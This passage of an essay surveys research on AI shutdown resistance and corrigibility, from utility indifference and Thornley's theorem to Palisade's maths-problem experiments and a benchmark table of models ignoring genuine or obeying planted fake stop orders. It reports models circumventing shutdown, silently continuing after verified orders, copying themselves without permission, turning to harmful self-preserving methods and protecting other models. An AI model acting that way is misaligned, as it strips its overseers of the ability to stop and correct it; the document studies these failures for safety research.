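Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change. They extend the result to ideal learning agents that no real computer could run. But the proof covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. A language model's training text describes off switches, and the model can reason about one that nobody has pressed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who study when an agent would choose to permit interruption, describe their work as complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's, which shows how to interrupt an agent without disturbing its learning.

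### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Such a system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, it tends to repair safety measures that break, and it keeps itself correctable as it changes.

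Researchers have studied ways to keep an agent from resisting shutdown by adjusting what it values. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (2010), in which Armstrong imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI that wants to survive would try to gain control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong suggested making the AI indifferent to the explosion. For example, if an agent expects 100 units of value from continuing and none from shutdown, its designer can credit it with 100 units when somebody shuts it down. The agent then has nothing to gain by preventing the shutdown or causing it.

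Indifference has a serious weakness in agents that copy themselves. An agent that doesn't care whether it has a working switch won't put any effort into repairing one and has no reason to put one in its copies. Soares and colleagues wanted the shutdown behaviour to carry over whenever a system modified itself or built another system, but they found no proposal that met all their requirements. *Corrigibility* describes the problem as "wide-open" in its abstract.

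The credit also has to be exactly right. If it were 120 instead of 100, the agent would try to get itself shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) argues that this could be useful, because an AI that escaped human control would then switch itself off rather than harm people. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than it looks, but an agent with a wallet would have more ways than most to provoke people into shutting it down.

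### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley narrowed the problem to creating an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*).

Thornley proved that these requirements conflict for a large class of agents. The proof has six assumptions, most of them standard in theories of rational choice, such as that an agent preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most contested is that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. Most agents would resist shutdown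 because they can achieve more while they are running.

One approach is to build an agent that has no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time. It could still prefer earning $300 over three months to earning $200 over three months, but it would have no preference between either of these and any outcome that lasted four months. Thornley and several colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The agents learned to choose almost at random between the long game and the short one, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they got.

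Thorstad objects that this makes an agent give up too much. If the short game is worth one coin and the long game ten, an agent that chooses evenly between them averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets ten. This seems especially awkward for a self-sustaining agent, because paying next month's rent is mostly a way to keep running for longer, and an agent that chooses evenly between short and long games has no reason to spend money on that. Its maker could have the scaffold pay the rent automatically, but then the agent would no longer be working out for itself how to stay in business.

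Thorstad also doubts that the theorem describes agents people would build. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but still stop on request, either because it respects people's wishes or because the request is evidence that something is going badly wrong. He makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training gives no information about how an agent will behave in situations it hasn't met. He writes that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either.

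These are good objections when the agent already cares about people's wishes. Pure profit-seekers don't, so Thorstad's argument gives little reassurance about them, but nobody has built one. People build agents from language models trained to follow instructions, then give them a goal in a paragraph of text. We need experiments to find out how agents with this mix of training and prompted goals behave.

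### Palisade's maths problems

In 2025 Palisade Research gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and answered more problems. They ran more than 100,000 trials, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026).

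Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time when nobody had told them to allow it. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when they made it clear that the model should comply even with its task unfinished, and to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction."

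The wording and placement of the instruction evidently mattered a lot, because *Existential Indifference* reports interference rates of up to 97 percent even when models were explicitly told not to interfere. Press coverage described the results as signs of a will to live. A typical headline, from TRT World in 2025, was *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*.

### Did the models misunderstand?

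Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, offered a simpler explanation. The models had been instructed both to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, without a clear statement of which took priority. They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When they instructed the models to put shutdown first and explained how to comply, the resistance fell to zero. It stayed there when they added that the machine would be wiped and the model replaced by a better one, which should have led to resistance if the models were trying to survive.

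They also moved the shutdown to the end of the task, and all three models complied every time, even with the original, less clear instructions. This is good evidence against a general wish to stay switched on, since such a wish would remain after the last maths problem was done.

Palisade's researchers replied that they agreed with much of this. They had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and they also thought the main cause was a drive to finish the task. But they disputed that clearer instructions solved the problem. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, they found that removing the ambiguity lowered resistance but "often does not eliminate it, even when the prompt is quite stringent". They added that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world. Rajamanoharan and Nanda hadn't tested Grok 4, the model on which clear instructions worked worst.

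The two groups disagree less about why the models resisted shutdown than about how reassuring that explanation is. If a sentence in the instructions can stop the resistance, an owner who thinks to include it is safe. But the argument about instrumental goals assumes only that the agent has an unfinished task, not that it has a survival instinct, and several of these models did resist when their instructions didn't tell them not to.

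Thorstad adds that the experiment covered only one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He doesn't think we can infer that a future system would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe.

### Seven newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, October 2026) is a larger test of current models. The researchers inserted an order to stop into recordings of agents doing programming work and asked seven models how they would continue. The order might mention an emergency, a cancelled task or an exhausted budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check whether the order carried its trusted operator's signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the source of the recordings.

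The researchers had also run a smaller test without signatures. In some runs, they hid a fake order to stop in a file the agent had to read, and the correct response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Ignored a genuine order, signature check available | Ignored a genuine order, no check | Obeyed a fake order, no check |
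|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (open-weight) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a model that readily obeys its owner may also obey a stranger. Gemini ignored few genuine orders, but a rival could have stopped it with a line of text in a spreadsheet. Fable 5 was almost impossible to fool, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine orders. Once it could check signatures, it ignored none. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion, and signing stop commands helps models obey genuine orders and reject fake ones.

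Signing the orders doesn't completely solve these problems. In the recordings of real developers' work, about 61 percent of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. Some models explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was almost gone, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the runs without signatures, models ignored this budget warning more often than any other order, up to 31 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench. A self-sustaining agent would see similar messages whenever its business was doing badly.

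Few of the failures looked like rebellion. In 77 percent of the failures in runs without signatures, the model silently kept working. Grok 4.6 complied far more often than Grok 4 did in Palisade's experiment, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

Even a low failure rate matters when there are many copies. If 10,000 copies receive a stop order and each has a 1 percent chance of ignoring it, about 100 will keep running. The same number survived in the earlier example, where 1 percent of the copies had no kill switch, but their descendants lacked the switch too. A copy that ignores one order by chance will probably obey the next, so a second order would leave about one copy running and a third would almost certainly stop any that remained. Repeating the order works much less well if the survivors share something that makes them ignore it, such as an instruction never to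 stop.

### An agent told to keep itself running

In Palisade's experiment and in *ShutdownMod*, the models had ordinary tasks, such as solving a problem or repairing a program. They were not instructed to keep running, which Automaton's central rule effectively requires. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about self-sustaining agents, and some of the most reassuring ones may not carry over. The DeepMind researchers found perfect compliance with shutdown once the task was finished, but a self-sustaining agent's task is never finished. Their other remedy was to tell the model clearly that shutdown came first, but anyone who copies an agent's code can delete that instruction.

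A few experiments have put models under a threat closer to bankruptcy. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested agents on 1,000 scenarios in which they were threatened, and began with one in which a company would dismiss its agent if it kept losing money. Most of the models turned to risky or harmful methods to preserve themselves. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), warning agents that failure would lead to shutdown made some of them more likely to copy themselves without permission, though Claude models stayed stable. The effect of a threat therefore depends heavily on which model the agent runs on.

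Results like these are easy to overinterpret. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed older models in a simulated landscape and told them to cross it. Nearly all of them obeyed when the route was safe, but for four models compliance fell to 33.3 percent when the route led through deadly poison. The paper calls this evidence of "genuine survival instincts", yet it also found that some models seemed to treat the situation as a strategy game. Avoiding the poison could also serve the task, since an agent that dies can't complete the crossing. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) interprets a similar test more cautiously, counting answers that avoid shutdown as behaviour without inferring that the model has any motive to preserve itself.

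An agent's motive for refusing to stop affects what its owner should expect next, though it may not matter much to him at the time. A model that is only following its instruction to stay in business should also follow a clear instruction to close the business, but one that came to value its own survival during training might not. Biyani and colleagues point out that their test can't detect the second kind, because all the goals in the test came from the text the model was given.

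Their test also starts when the shutdown order arrives, so an agent that had talked its owner out of giving the order would get a perfect score. Copies of an agent might also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew the others existed.

A self-sustaining agent could become hard to switch off without intending to. It might pay for a second copy of itself in case its host fails, just as any sensible business keeps backups. If the owner then orders the first copy to stop, it can obey at once while the second keeps running.
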